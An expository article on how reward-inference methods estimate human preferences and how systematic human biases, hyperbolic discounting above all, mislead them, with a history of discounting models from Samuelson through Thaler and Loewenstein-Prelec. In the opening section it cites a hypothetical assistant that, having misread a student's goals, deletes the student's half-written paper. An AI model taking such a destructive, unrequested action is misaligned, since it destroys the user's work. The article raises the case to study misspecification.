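# Optimism, illusions of control, the peak-end rule and temporal discounting: human biases in reward inference

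## How a machine infers what people want, and why human error matters

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what the person does or says. It produces a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how much the person wants it. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, such as recordings of an expert driver, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and computes good behaviour. Inferring a reward function is attractive because writing one by hand is hard and a badly written one can have unintended side effects, whereas people constantly give evidence of what they want. That evidence comes from human decisions, which contain errors, so anyone who builds such a system has to assume something about the errors.

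*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. Several combinations of goal and error could explain this behaviour.

| What the student wants | The error in the student's planning |
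|---|---|
| To finish earlier | Underestimates how long the writing takes |
| To finish even later | Overestimates how long the writing takes |
| Long nights of writing, for their own sake | Gives near rewards too much weight |
| To lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it | None |

Most people would instinctively pick the top row, which describes an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. A program lacks that instinct, and one designed to assume that people choose well apart from random slips cannot tell the top row from the one below. The choice of reading matters once a machine acts on it. Shah and colleagues point out that a helpful assistant using the third reading might delete the half-written paper so that the student can have the joy of writing it again.

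### The vocabulary of decision processes

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the student, this includes the pages written, the days left and perhaps the tiredness. An action is something the person can do in a state, such as working tonight or going to bed. The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a,s')$ is the number that the reward function gives to that step. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1.

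The demonstrator is the person whose actions serve as evidence. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for which action the person takes in each state. A planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, given how the world works. An observer sees at best the policy, while the reward function and the planner are hidden. Without any restriction on the planner, even unlimited observation of the person's behaviour cannot determine the reward function.

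The standard planner is a perfect one, and the Bellman equation defines it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

$V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the total discounted reward a person can expect from there by always choosing the best action. The brackets contain the reward for the next step plus the value of the state it leads to, which is multiplied by $\gamma$ because it comes later. The sum averages this quantity over the possible next states, weighting each by its real probability, and the $\max$ picks the action with the highest average. $V$ appears on both sides, so a computer can solve for it by starting from any guess, applying the right-hand side repeatedly, and stopping when the numbers settle. Researchers use $Q(s,a)$ to mean the average for action $a$, so $V(s)$ is the largest $Q(s,a)$.

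The equation makes some strong assumptions about people. It assumes that they plan using the true probabilities, and that rewards add up, so two dull hours count twice as much as one. It also applies $\gamma$ once per step, so a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. The ratio between the weights of two dates therefore stays the same as they draw nearer, and the person never reverses a plan merely because time has passed.

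Suppose that, on the evening before a deadline, working through the night gives the student a reward of $-2$ and a 60% chance of submitting in the morning, while going to bed gives a reward of 0 and a 30% chance. Submitting is worth 10, missing the deadline is worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $Q(\text{work}) = -2 + 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 3.4$ and $Q(\text{bed}) = 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 2.7$, so a perfect planner always works through the night.

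### Boltzmann rationality

Real people sometimes go to bed. A learner that allowed only perfect planners would have to rule out the true reward function at the first lapse, so most researchers use a softer assumption, Boltzmann rationality: people choose better actions more often, with random errors whose size one parameter sets. The probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value,

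$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. With two options only the difference between their values matters, here 0.7 in favour of working. At $\beta = 0$ the student tosses a coin. At $\beta = 1$ the student works on 67% of such evenings, at $\beta = 5$ on 97%, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the perfect planner comes back. The size of the stakes has a similar effect: if the difference were 7 instead of 0.7, a student with $\beta = 1$ would work on 99.9% of evenings. Expensive mistakes are rare under this assumption and cheap ones common, which is a good part of its appeal.

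*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites work by Luce from 1959 for the formula, and cautions that it describes an inability to optimise but not learning, so a demonstrator who improves with practice needs a further model. The formula is still the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses it for its experts, calling it "the standard Boltzmann rationality model". It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The probability that a rater prefers one answer depends on $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' rewards.

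### From behaviour back to reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir set out the usual method for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They observed that there is rarely a single best answer. In a small example of theirs, a demonstrator keeps returning to the same few states, and a high reward at any one of three states would explain it. They therefore assigned a probability to every candidate reward function.

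1. List the candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability, which expresses what seems plausible before any observation. For a task with a goal, say, one might expect most states to carry little reward and a few to carry a lot.
2. For each candidate, solve the Bellman equation and work out how probable each of the observed actions would be if that candidate were true.
3. Multiply each prior by those probabilities and rescale so that the results sum to one. This is Bayes' theorem, and it yields the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the observations.

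In symbols, for observed pairs of state and action $D = \{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)\}$,

$$P(r|D) \propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_r(a_i|s_i)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the Boltzmann policy for candidate $r$. The multiplication is legitimate only if the person follows one unchanging policy throughout, which Ramachandran and Amir assume outright. The probabilities of the world's own moves drop out, since they are the same for every candidate. Most of the computing goes into solving the Bellman equation anew for each candidate, and Ramachandran and Amir save effort by moving between neighbouring reward functions and reusing the previous policy, which seldom changes much.

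Suppose the learner knows that $\beta$ is 1 and considers only two possible values for submitting, 10 and 15, which it treats as equally likely. The student works on 67% of evenings if the value is 10 and on 89% if it is 15. Seeing the student work one night raises the probability of 15 only from 50% to 57%, because the student would probably work under either value.

### Random error and systematic error

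Suppose the learner observes a hundred such evenings and the true value is 10. A student who judges the odds correctly works on about 67 evenings and goes to bed on the other 33. The 33 lapses don't mislead the learner, because its model predicts lapses at that rate, and it ends up assigning the right answer a probability above 99.99%. Random errors like these scatter around what the person wants, so more observations average them out.

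Suppose instead that the student is too optimistic about the odds. Submitting is still worth 10, but the student overrates both chances of success by half, at 90% and 45%. The student now sees a difference of 2.05 between the options and works on about 89 evenings out of a hundred. A student with accurate beliefs who valued submitting at 15 would do the same. The learner treats the student's beliefs as accurate, so after a hundred evenings it gives the incorrect value of 15 a probability above 99.99%. This error is systematic, meaning that it pushes every observation in the same direction, so more evenings of data make the learner more confident in the wrong value. The cause is misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and how the person actually decides.

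In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a somewhat tedious paper and can work or relax each day. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a fully rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never. The simulated Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days, a learner that assumed good planning plus random noise inferred with very high confidence that she did not care about the paper, meaning that finishing it was worth less to her than the tedium. When she finished it, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because heavy noise was the only explanation left. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, never inferred with high confidence that she didn't care.

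Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point with the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still misjudge what the person values. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right reward function, which is awkward because researchers ordinarily evaluate machine learning models by how well they predict.

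Lowering $\beta$ doesn't fix this, because it makes the learner expect more random error when the actual errors lean in one direction. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of using a fixed $\beta$ for human raters because it in effect treats every departure from the reward function as uniform noise.

How much human error matters depends on the task. Christiano wrote in 2015 that a simple error model works well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally, but would probably fail for designing a city or running a company. More fundamentally, he argued that a perfect model of human behaviour only lets a machine imitate people. To do better than they do, the machine must identify which parts of their behaviour were mistakes, which is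 why Christiano called the error model "the main affair".

### Four biases and where they enter

The psychological literature describes far more biases than anyone has built into a reward learner. Four of them are useful to study together because they affect different parts of a decision, and the student could have all four. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe biases of these kinds as changes to particular terms of the Bellman equation.

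Optimism bias distorts beliefs about outcomes by making people overestimate the chance of good ones for themselves or underestimate the chance of bad ones. The student, for example, expects the experiments to work first time. The illusion of control makes people overestimate their own influence over an outcome, so the student thinks that the finishing date depends on effort alone, when it also depends on a slow co-author. Under the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last, which distorts how they add up its moments. The student remembers the previous paper as one exciting result and a happy submission, and the dull weeks in between hardly count. Hyperbolic discounting distorts how people weight time by multiplying the value of a reward at delay $t$ by $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets the strength of the effect. The student prefers an evening off tonight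 to a finished paper next month, but would have preferred the paper if both had been far off.

Optimism bias and the illusion of control both act on the transition probabilities and are easily confused. Optimism bias depends on how good an outcome is, whereas the illusion of control depends on how closely the outcome seems to follow from the action. A person under the illusion of control can therefore be as sure of causing a disaster as a success. Of the four biases, the peak-end rule fits the equation least well, because it concerns judgements of the past, while the equation describes choices about the future. It leads to planning errors only if people choose their next experience by how they remember the last one.

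## Models of discounting from Samuelson to Thaler, 1937 to 1981

The discount factor $\gamma$ in the Bellman equation comes from economics. Economists had written about impatience for a century before they gave it a formula, and they explained it with psychology. The Scottish economist John Rae, the first to study the subject, in 1834, thought that concern for one's heirs and a habit of self-restraint make people save, while the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure make them spend. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added in 1889 that people are bad at imagining their future wants. In 1937, Paul Samuelson's *A Note on Measurement of Utility* replaced these psychological explanations with a single number. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace how that number became the standard account of choice over time, although Samuelson himself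 had little faith in it.

### Samuelson's formula

Time was not Samuelson's main subject. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows, he wanted to measure utility, the economists' term for what a reward function describes. Ordinary purchases reveal only a ranking of one basket of goods over another, and infinitely many sets of numbers fit the same ranking. To single out one set, Samuelson imagined giving a person a sum of money at the start of a period and watching how fast the person spends it. Prices and tastes stay fixed, and unspent money earns interest at a rate $r$. He assumed that the person spends so as to maximise

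$$J = \int_0^b U(x(t))\, e^{-\pi t}\, dt$$

where $x(t)$ is the rate of spending at time $t$, $U$ is the utility of spending at that rate, $b$ is the end of the period and $\pi$ is the rate at which the person discounts future utility. Economists now usually write the model in separate periods, as

$$U_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{k} u(c_{t+k})$$

where $c_{t+k}$ is consumption $k$ periods ahead, $T$ is the last period and $\rho$ is the discount rate per period. The fraction is the $\gamma$ of the Bellman equation, so a discount rate of 5% a year corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.95.

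Samuelson then worked backwards from spending to utility. A person who is maximising $J$ cannot gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. A dollar saved until time $t$ grows by $e^{rt}$, while the utility it buys there shrinks by $e^{-\pi t}$, so the extra utility from one more dollar of spending must satisfy

$$U'(x(t)) = \lambda e^{(\pi - r)t}$$

with $\lambda$ a constant that depends on the size of the original sum. An observer who knows $r$ and $\pi$ can calculate the right-hand side for every date, and each date of the spending record then gives one point on the curve of marginal utility. Suppose that the interest rate is 10% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and spending grows by 5% a year. By the time spending has doubled, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the person as at the start. An observer with the same record who wrongly took the discount rate to be zero would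 conclude that it was worth a quarter as much. Samuelson suggested finding $\pi$ by experiment, by varying the interest rate until the person spends at a constant pace, at which point $r$ and $\pi$ are equal.

Samuelson introduced the discounted-utility model to economics as an assumption about how people plan, which he used to infer their utility from their choices. This is reward inference. He chose the model partly because it made the inference problem solvable.

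Samuelson took $\pi$ to be constant "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", though Fievet remarks that readers may never find a second instance. Towards the end of the article he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral, and he denied any connection between his utility and welfare. In 1952 he returned to another weakness of the formula, which adds up the periods as if they were unrelated. He pointed out that the wine he drank yesterday affects how he chooses between wine and milk today.

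### How the formula became the standard

Economists adopted the model almost at once, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public decisions such as cost-benefit analysis. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to the model's simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula. Nobody had shown by experiment that the model was true. Samuelson and the economists before him had relied on introspection and personal observation.

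Koopmans (1960) gave discounting models a further boost in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. He began with postulates about how someone ranks programmes of consumption that go on for ever, and proved that the postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Some of the postulates are technical, while two have more psychological content. Among the technical ones, continuity requires that a slight change in a programme not make its utility jump, and sensitivity requires that a change in consumption can make some difference to utility.

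Non-complementarity requires that the ranking of what happens later should not depend on what happens in the first period, nor the other way round. A person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight, to take an example from Frederick and colleagues, may not depend on having eaten Italian food last night. Stationarity concerns a shift in time. In the notation of HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, it requires that

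$$S(C_1, {}_2C) \ge S(C_1, {}_2C') \iff S({}_2C) \ge S({}_2C')$$

where $S$ is the utility of a programme, $C_1$ is consumption in the first period, and ${}_2C$ and ${}_2C'$ are two possible continuations from the second period onwards. If two programmes begin in the same way, the person must rank them as if the shared beginning were gone and everything after it came one period sooner. Somebody who prefers a course of study beginning next year to a job beginning next year, with this year the same in either case, must also prefer the course if both could begin now.

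When utility is a weighted sum over periods, stationarity implies constant discounting. Stationarity requires that rankings stay the same when every outcome is moved one period earlier, which happens only if the ratio of each period's weight to the previous period's is constant.

Koopmans wanted to show that certain assumptions logically compel a person to be impatient, not to describe real people. He conceded that the postulate of non-complementarity was not very realistic, since goods consumed in different periods can easily affect each other. In later work he argued that someone who earns interest on savings and values future consumption as much as present consumption always does better by waiting a little longer to spend the savings, and so never spends them. Frederick and colleagues object that this argument requires an infinite life and a desire for more consumption that hardly weakens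 as consumption grows. They also think that most readers missed the point of the 1960 article, and that its axioms made the model look better founded than either Samuelson or Koopmans had claimed.

### Which plans survive the passage of time

A stationary ranking is made on a single day. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens on later days, when the same person is free to reconsider but nothing unexpected has happened and their tastes are unchanged. Samuelson had observed in 1937 that the person in his model would spend the same amounts even if the discounting restarted at every moment. Strotz proved that only exponential discounting has this property.

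He first separated two reasons for giving a date special weight. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or he might value it more as the day draws near. His birthday falls on the same date whenever he thinks about it, so it never gives him a reason to change his plan. The proof concerns only the second reason, because the date's distance from the present changes every day.

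Let $w(t)$ be the weight on a reward at delay $t$, with $w(0) = 1$. When the person compares a reward at delay $t$ with another at delay $t+1$, what counts is the ratio $w(t+1)/w(t)$. A day later the same two rewards are at delays $t-1$ and $t$, and the ratio is $w(t)/w(t-1)$. The comparison is sure to come out the same way only if

$$\frac{w(t+1)}{w(t)} = \frac{w(t)}{w(t-1)} \quad \text{for every } t \ge 1.$$

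All the ratios must therefore equal the first one, $w(1)/w(0)$. If we call this ratio $\gamma$, then $w(t) = \gamma^t$. Conversely, if $w(t) = \gamma^t$, each passing day multiplies the weight of every remaining reward by $1/\gamma$, which leaves every comparison between them unchanged.

If the ratios differ anywhere, the person's preference between some pair of rewards will reverse as time passes. Suppose the weights for today, tomorrow and the day after are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. A person offered a reward of 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after values them at 3 and 4, and plans to wait for the 10. When tomorrow comes, the rewards are worth 6 and 5, so the person takes the 6.

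Strotz worked in continuous time, where the condition is that the logarithm of the discount function falls at a constant rate. He called this the "harmony case" and saw no reason why people should naturally meet the condition. Arthur Pigou had blamed impatience on a defect in our mental telescope, and Strotz pointed out that nobody had explained why the defect should follow an exponential curve. He guessed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

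The proof assumes that the person applies the same function $w$ on every date. Frederick and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who discounts at one constant rate this year and a different one next year. That person discounts exponentially on any given day but still abandons plans.

### Precommitment and consistent planning

People who keep abandoning their plans may learn to expect it, and Strotz described two ways of coping. The first is precommitment, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. The article's epigraph is the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and ignore him if he begs for release. Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up some interest. He explained Christmas savings clubs and some insurance policies in the same way, since their returns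 were too low to justify them otherwise. He thought people do not precommit more often because the future is uncertain and they also want to keep their options open.

The alternative is consistent planning, in which the person accepts that future selves will do as they like and chooses the best plan that they will actually carry out. In Strotz's mathematics, such a person behaves like an exponential discounter, at the steep rate that applies to the immediate future. The result depends on letting the person commit for a vanishingly short interval at each moment. Strotz admitted that the case of choosing one period's consumption at a time seemed more complex, and that his work on it was incomplete. Where the result holds, it can mislead an observer. The person never reverses a plan, so the record contains no sign of inner conflict, and the obvious conclusion is that the person has stable preferences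 and cares very little about the future.

Strotz used the term "spendthrifts" for people who fail to recognise the conflict. Economists today call agents naive if they don't foresee their change of mind and sophisticated if they do.

Strotz also asked which of the conflicting preferences should count. The same question arises whenever a machine tries to serve someone's wishes. If someone today wants to save next month, but when the month comes wants to spend, respecting the individual's choice doesn't settle which preference to follow, because in effect two individuals are choosing. He thought the ethical question might have no answer. As a practical compromise, he would trust people to divide resources between future dates, provided none of the dates was close. In his example, Mr Smith in the 1950s is as good a judge as anyone of how to weigh his needs in 1960 against his needs in 1970.

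Strotz drew his evidence from everyday observation. The American army attracted volunteers by letting their service begin with a furlough, and car dealers advertised that buyers need pay nothing for two months. He also made sweeping generalisations about poorer Americans who splurge on pay-day. The writers he cited on this splurging blamed anxiety about low and irregular income. Strotz preferred his own explanation, but the behaviour fits both, and no one had run an experiment that could distinguish between them. Economists took little notice of his article at first. Grüne-Yanoff (2016) reports in *Interdisciplinary success without integration* that economics journals cited it only 24 times before 1980 and more than 420 times afterwards.

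### A conflict between generations

The formula that economists now use most often for impatience about the present started out as a model of national saving. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, considered a series of generations, each of which decides how much to save and cannot bind the next. Each generation values its own consumption fully and scales down that of all its descendants by a common factor. With $b$ for that factor, its objective is

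$$U_t = u(c_t) + b\left[\gamma u(c_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 u(c_{t+2}) + \dots\right]$$

When $b$ is 1, each generation is a perfect altruist and the discounting is exponential. When $b$ is smaller, the weights are $1, b\gamma, b\gamma^2$ and so on. The ratio of the second weight to the first is $b\gamma$ and every later ratio is $\gamma$, so by Strotz's proof later generations will not follow the plan.

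Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $b$ be 0.5. The present generation would like its children to give up 10 units so that its grandchildren gain 15, because it gives children and grandchildren the same weight. But when their turn comes, the children count their own 10 units in full and the grandchildren's 15 at half, which makes 7.5, so they refuse. A generation that understands this has to consider what its successors will do when it chooses how much to save, so consistent planning becomes a game between generations. Economists later applied the same formula to the successive selves of one person, under the name quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

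### From pigeons to a hyperbola

Psychologists reached the problem by way of an experiment on how pigeons divide their effort. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein, who ran a pigeon laboratory at Harvard, gave birds two keys to peck. Each key delivered grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval, and the average interval differed between the keys. The share of pecks that each key received matched the share of grain it delivered, as Ainslie (2015) recounts, so a key that paid out three times as often got three times as many pecks. When experimenters varied the size of the deliveries, pecking matched the sizes. When they put a delay between the successful peck and the grain, pecking was in inverse proportion to the delay. Together these findings make up the matching law, which one can write as

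$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = \frac{A_1}{A_2} \times \frac{D_2}{D_1}$$

where $B$ is the rate of pecking at a key, $A$ the amount of grain and $D$ the delay.

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist by training who joined the laboratory in 1967, drew a conclusion that Herrnstein had not. If pecking reflects how much the bird values a reward, then that value is proportional to $A/D$, which is a hyperbolic function of delay. Suppose that one reward is twice as large as another and always comes four seconds later. The two are worth the same when the smaller is 4 seconds away and the larger is 8 seconds away. The bird should favour the larger reward when both are further away than this, and the smaller when both are nearer.

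The original set-up could not test this, because a bird that spreads its pecks over two keys never makes a single decision between two rewards. Ainslie instead used separate trials, in which the bird chose either a small reward soon or a large one later. Grüne-Yanoff credits this change with making the psychologists' results comparable to the economists' discount functions, since it let Ainslie plot the effect of a reward against its delay. Ainslie says it took six years to show that pigeons have the expected conflict. He first drew the curves in a 1975 paper, where he also coined the term "hyperbolic discounting".

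The pigeons switched their preference from the larger reward to the smaller as both came closer. In experiments that Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons also learned to use a device whose only effect was to block their own later switch. These experiments are better evidence than the switch alone that the change in preference is systematic. A switch towards the smaller reward could be a lapse of attention, but random lapses do not explain why an animal would act in advance to prevent switches in one particular direction. The experiments are also the closest pigeon equivalent of Strotz's precommitment, and they count against the view that self-binding requires human reasoning about the future.

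The expression $A/D$ cannot be quite right, since it makes any reward infinitely valuable at zero delay. The version that psychologists settled on, which Frederick and colleagues credit to Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

With the 1 added to the denominator, an immediate reward is worth its full amount $A$, and a reward at delay $1/k$ is worth half of it. At long delays the 1 has little effect, and the curve approaches the shape that Ainslie took from the matching law.

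Ainslie reports that human subjects did not show the reversal when experimenters paid them small amounts of money during a session, but did show it when the reward was relief from a loud noise or when the money was weeks, months or years away. People can't spend money they receive during a session until it ends, which may be why it doesn't tempt them as grain tempts a hungry pigeon.

### A reversal in numbers

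Frederick and colleagues illustrate the effect with someone who would take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but \$110 in 31 days over \$100 in 30. Mazur's formula produces both choices if $k$ is, say, 0.25 per day. The \$100 now is worth 100, and the \$110 tomorrow is worth $110/1.25 = 88$. The \$100 in 30 days is worth $100/8.5$, or about 11.8, and the \$110 in 31 days is worth $110/8.75$, or about 12.6.

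| Days until the \$100 | Value of the \$100 | Value of the \$110, one day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.8 | 12.6 | \$110 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 29.3 | \$110 |
| 6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | Neither |
| 3 | 57.1 | 55.0 | \$100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | \$100 |

A person with this discount function plans to wait for the \$110 and sticks to the plan for 24 days. Six days before the first payment, they value the two options equally, and after that they prefer the \$100. Their preference changes because the ratio between the weights on consecutive days depends on the delay. It is 0.8 for the first day of delay and about 0.97 for the thirty-first, and the extra \$10 is worth a day's wait only if the ratio is above $100/110$, or about 0.91. An exponential discounter has the same ratio at every delay, so their choice never changes.

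Any $k$ above 0.1 per day gives the same two choices, while a person with a smaller $k$ waits for the \$110 every time. So if someone never reverses on one pair of offers, that doesn't show that they discount exponentially.

Most of the evidence for the table is also indirect. Experimenters usually ask a person both questions on the same day, one about now and one about next month. This tests stationarity, the postulate about a single day's ranking. To test whether the person changes their mind over time, experimenters would have to ask again after thirty days. Frederick and colleagues note that researchers tend to infer a change of mind from the same-day answers, which is valid only if the person's discount function stays the same in the meantime.

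### Thaler's questionnaire

Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which the economist Richard Thaler asked subjects to imagine that they could have \$15 now and to name the sum that would make them equally happy to wait one month, one year or ten years. The median answers were \$20, \$50 and \$100.

| Delay | Median sum equal to \$15 now | Implied rate per year, counted from today | Implied rate per year, counted from the previous delay |
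|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | \$20 | 345% | 345% |
| 1 year | \$50 | 120% | 100% |
| 10 years | \$100 | 19% | 7.7% |

The rates assume continuous compounding, so \$20 in a month corresponds to a yearly rate of $12 \times \ln(20/15)$, or 3.45. Under exponential discounting, all the figures in the last two columns would be equal if people valued money in proportion to its amount, but the figures fall steeply. Someone who applied the one-month rate throughout would ask for about \$474 after a year and about 15 quadrillion dollars after ten years.

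A hyperbola fits much better, but still not well. The one-month answer implies a $k$ of 4 per year, and with that value Mazur's formula predicts \$75 after a year and \$615 after ten, well above what people asked for. Their discount rates fell faster with delay than a simple hyperbola predicts.

Thaler also varied the amount and whether it was a gain or a loss. On average, subjects were indifferent between \$15 now and \$60 in a year, between \$250 and \$350, and between \$3,000 and \$4,000, which imply yearly rates of 139%, 34% and 29%. The \$15 question produced \$60 here but \$50 in the other comparison, which indicates how imprecise such answers are. When subjects imagined a traffic fine that they could pay now or later, the rates were much lower than for gains. These results suggested that the rate depends on the size and sign of the outcome, which neither the exponential formula nor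 the hyperbola allows.

All the payments were imaginary. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Thaler thought real payments would raise "enormous tactical problems", since subjects might not believe that an experimenter would pay them in five years. The same doubt may have influenced their answers about imaginary payments, because a person who suspects the money will never arrive has good reason to ask for more. Economists and psychologists later made dozens of measurements, and their estimates of the discount rate varied enormously.

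### The constant factor in a reward learner

Samuelson used a constant discount factor for simplicity. Reward learners inherited it with the Bellman equation and keep it because it simplifies computation, a use he did not have in mind. The equation gives each state a single value $V(s)$, which applies both to someone already in the state and to someone who will reach it later. This works because moving everything one step away multiplies all values by the same $\gamma$ and leaves their order unchanged. Under hyperbolic discounting, the best action in a state can depend on how far away the person is when judging it, so one value per state is no longer enough.

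A learner that assumes exponential discounting cannot represent a preference reversal, whatever reward function it considers. Let $u(100)$ and $u(110)$ be the rewards for the two sums. Choosing \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow implies that $u(100) > \gamma u(110)$. Choosing \$110 in 31 days over \$100 in 30 implies that $\gamma^{31}u(110) > \gamma^{30}u(100)$, and dividing both sides by $\gamma^{30}$ gives $\gamma u(110) > u(100)$, which contradicts the first inequality. If the learner also assumes Boltzmann rationality, it has to treat at least one of the choices as a random mistake, however regularly the person makes it.

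Thaler's median answers pose another danger, because a learner with a constant discount factor can fit all three exactly by distorting the reward function. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.9 per year, indifference between \$15 now and \$50 in a year means that \$50 is worth 1.11 times as much as \$15, and indifference between \$15 now and \$100 in ten years means that \$100 is worth 2.87 times as much as \$15. Setting the value of \$20 slightly above that of \$15 fits the remaining answer. The learned reward function would imply that going from \$50 to \$100 matters about sixteen times as much to people as going from \$15 to \$50, and nothing in the fit to the data would reveal that the learner had mistaken impatience for an unusual preference about money.

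## Present bias and the trouble with measuring it, 1981 to now

Two patterns in Thaler's questionnaire reappeared in most of the studies that followed. People discount gains at a higher rate than losses, which economists call the sign effect, and small sums at a higher rate than large ones, which they call the magnitude effect. In several of the studies that Frederick and colleagues reviewed, a substantial share of subjects preferred to take a loss at once rather than postpone it, which amounts to a negative discount rate. The magnitude effect appeared among sums between \$2 and \$20 and among sums between \$10,000 and \$1,000,000, so a tendency to treat small sums as spending money and large ones as savings can't fully explain it.

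How much people discount a delayed reward also depends on how the delay is described. Loewenstein found in 1988 that people who did not expect a video recorder for another year would pay \$54 on average to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately demanded \$126 to wait a year. When Chapman offered people sequences of headaches with the same total pain, between 82% and 92% preferred the pain to lessen over time, although anyone who discounts the future should want the worst part last. Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to choose between two plans for five Saturday dinners. When the plans had one French dinner and four evenings at home, 89% chose to have the French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. When both plans ended with a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 51% did. The lobster dinner was the same in both plans, so under Koopmans's postulate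 of non-complementarity it should have made no difference.

It is unclear how many of these patterns are mistakes. Loewenstein and Sicherman told subjects that, if they saved suitably, a salary falling from \$27,000 to \$23,000 would let them spend more every year than one rising from \$23,000 to \$27,000. The subjects still preferred the rising salary, perhaps because they doubted that they would save. Frederick and Read found that the magnitude effect grew when the same people judged small and large sums in close succession, which suggests that people think it appropriate to discount the two at different rates. A reward learner should correct for errors but respect preferences, and it can't tell them apart from choices alone.

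### Loewenstein and Prelec's model

Loewenstein and Prelec (1992), in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, listed the anomalies and proposed a single model to account for them. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005), in *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice*, write the value of a plan that delivers outcomes $c_i$ at delays $t_i$ as

$$U = \sum_i v(c_i)\,\varphi(t_i)$$

where $\varphi$ is the discount function. The function $v$ comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person already expects to have, and it gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. This explains the video recorder, because people who must wait for something they expected today feel the delay as a loss.

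The model explains the magnitude effect by the shape of $v$, without any change in patience. Suppose a reward in a year always counts for 0.8 times as much as the same reward now, \$20 is worth 1.25 times as much to a person as \$10, and \$200 is worth 1.6 times as much as \$100. The person is indifferent between \$10 now and \$20 in a year, since $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$, but prefers \$200 in a year to \$100 now, since $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$. An observer who assumed that people value money in proportion to its amount would conclude that the person is more patient about large sums. The sign effect follows in the same way if doubling a loss raises its weight by a larger factor than doubling a gain does.

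The discount function follows from an assumption about postponement. Take someone who is indifferent between a small sum now and a larger one at delay $t$, and postpone the small sum by $s$. An exponential discounter stays indifferent if the larger sum also moves back by $s$. In the derivation by al-Nowaihi and Dhami, the person tolerates an additional wait of $\alpha st$, which implies

$$\varphi(s)\,\varphi(t) = \varphi(s + t + \alpha s t)$$

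Since $1 + \alpha(s + t + \alpha st)$ equals $(1+\alpha s)(1+\alpha t)$, the function $\varphi$ must turn a product of such terms into a product of discount weights. Only a power of $1+\alpha t$ does this, so

$$\varphi(t) = (1+\alpha t)^{-\rho/\alpha}$$

Here $\rho$ is the discount rate at zero delay and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rate falls as delay grows. At delay $t$ the rate is $\rho/(1+\alpha t)$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero the function becomes exponential, and when $\rho = \alpha$ it is Mazur's hyperbola.

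The additional parameter improves the fit to Thaler's medians of \$20, \$50 and \$100, which Mazur's formula missed by a wide margin. If people value money in proportion to its amount, an $\alpha$ of about 52 per year fits the one-year and ten-year answers exactly and predicts \$25 for one month. But this fit implies an initial discount rate of nearly 1,600% a year, which few people would recognise as their own.

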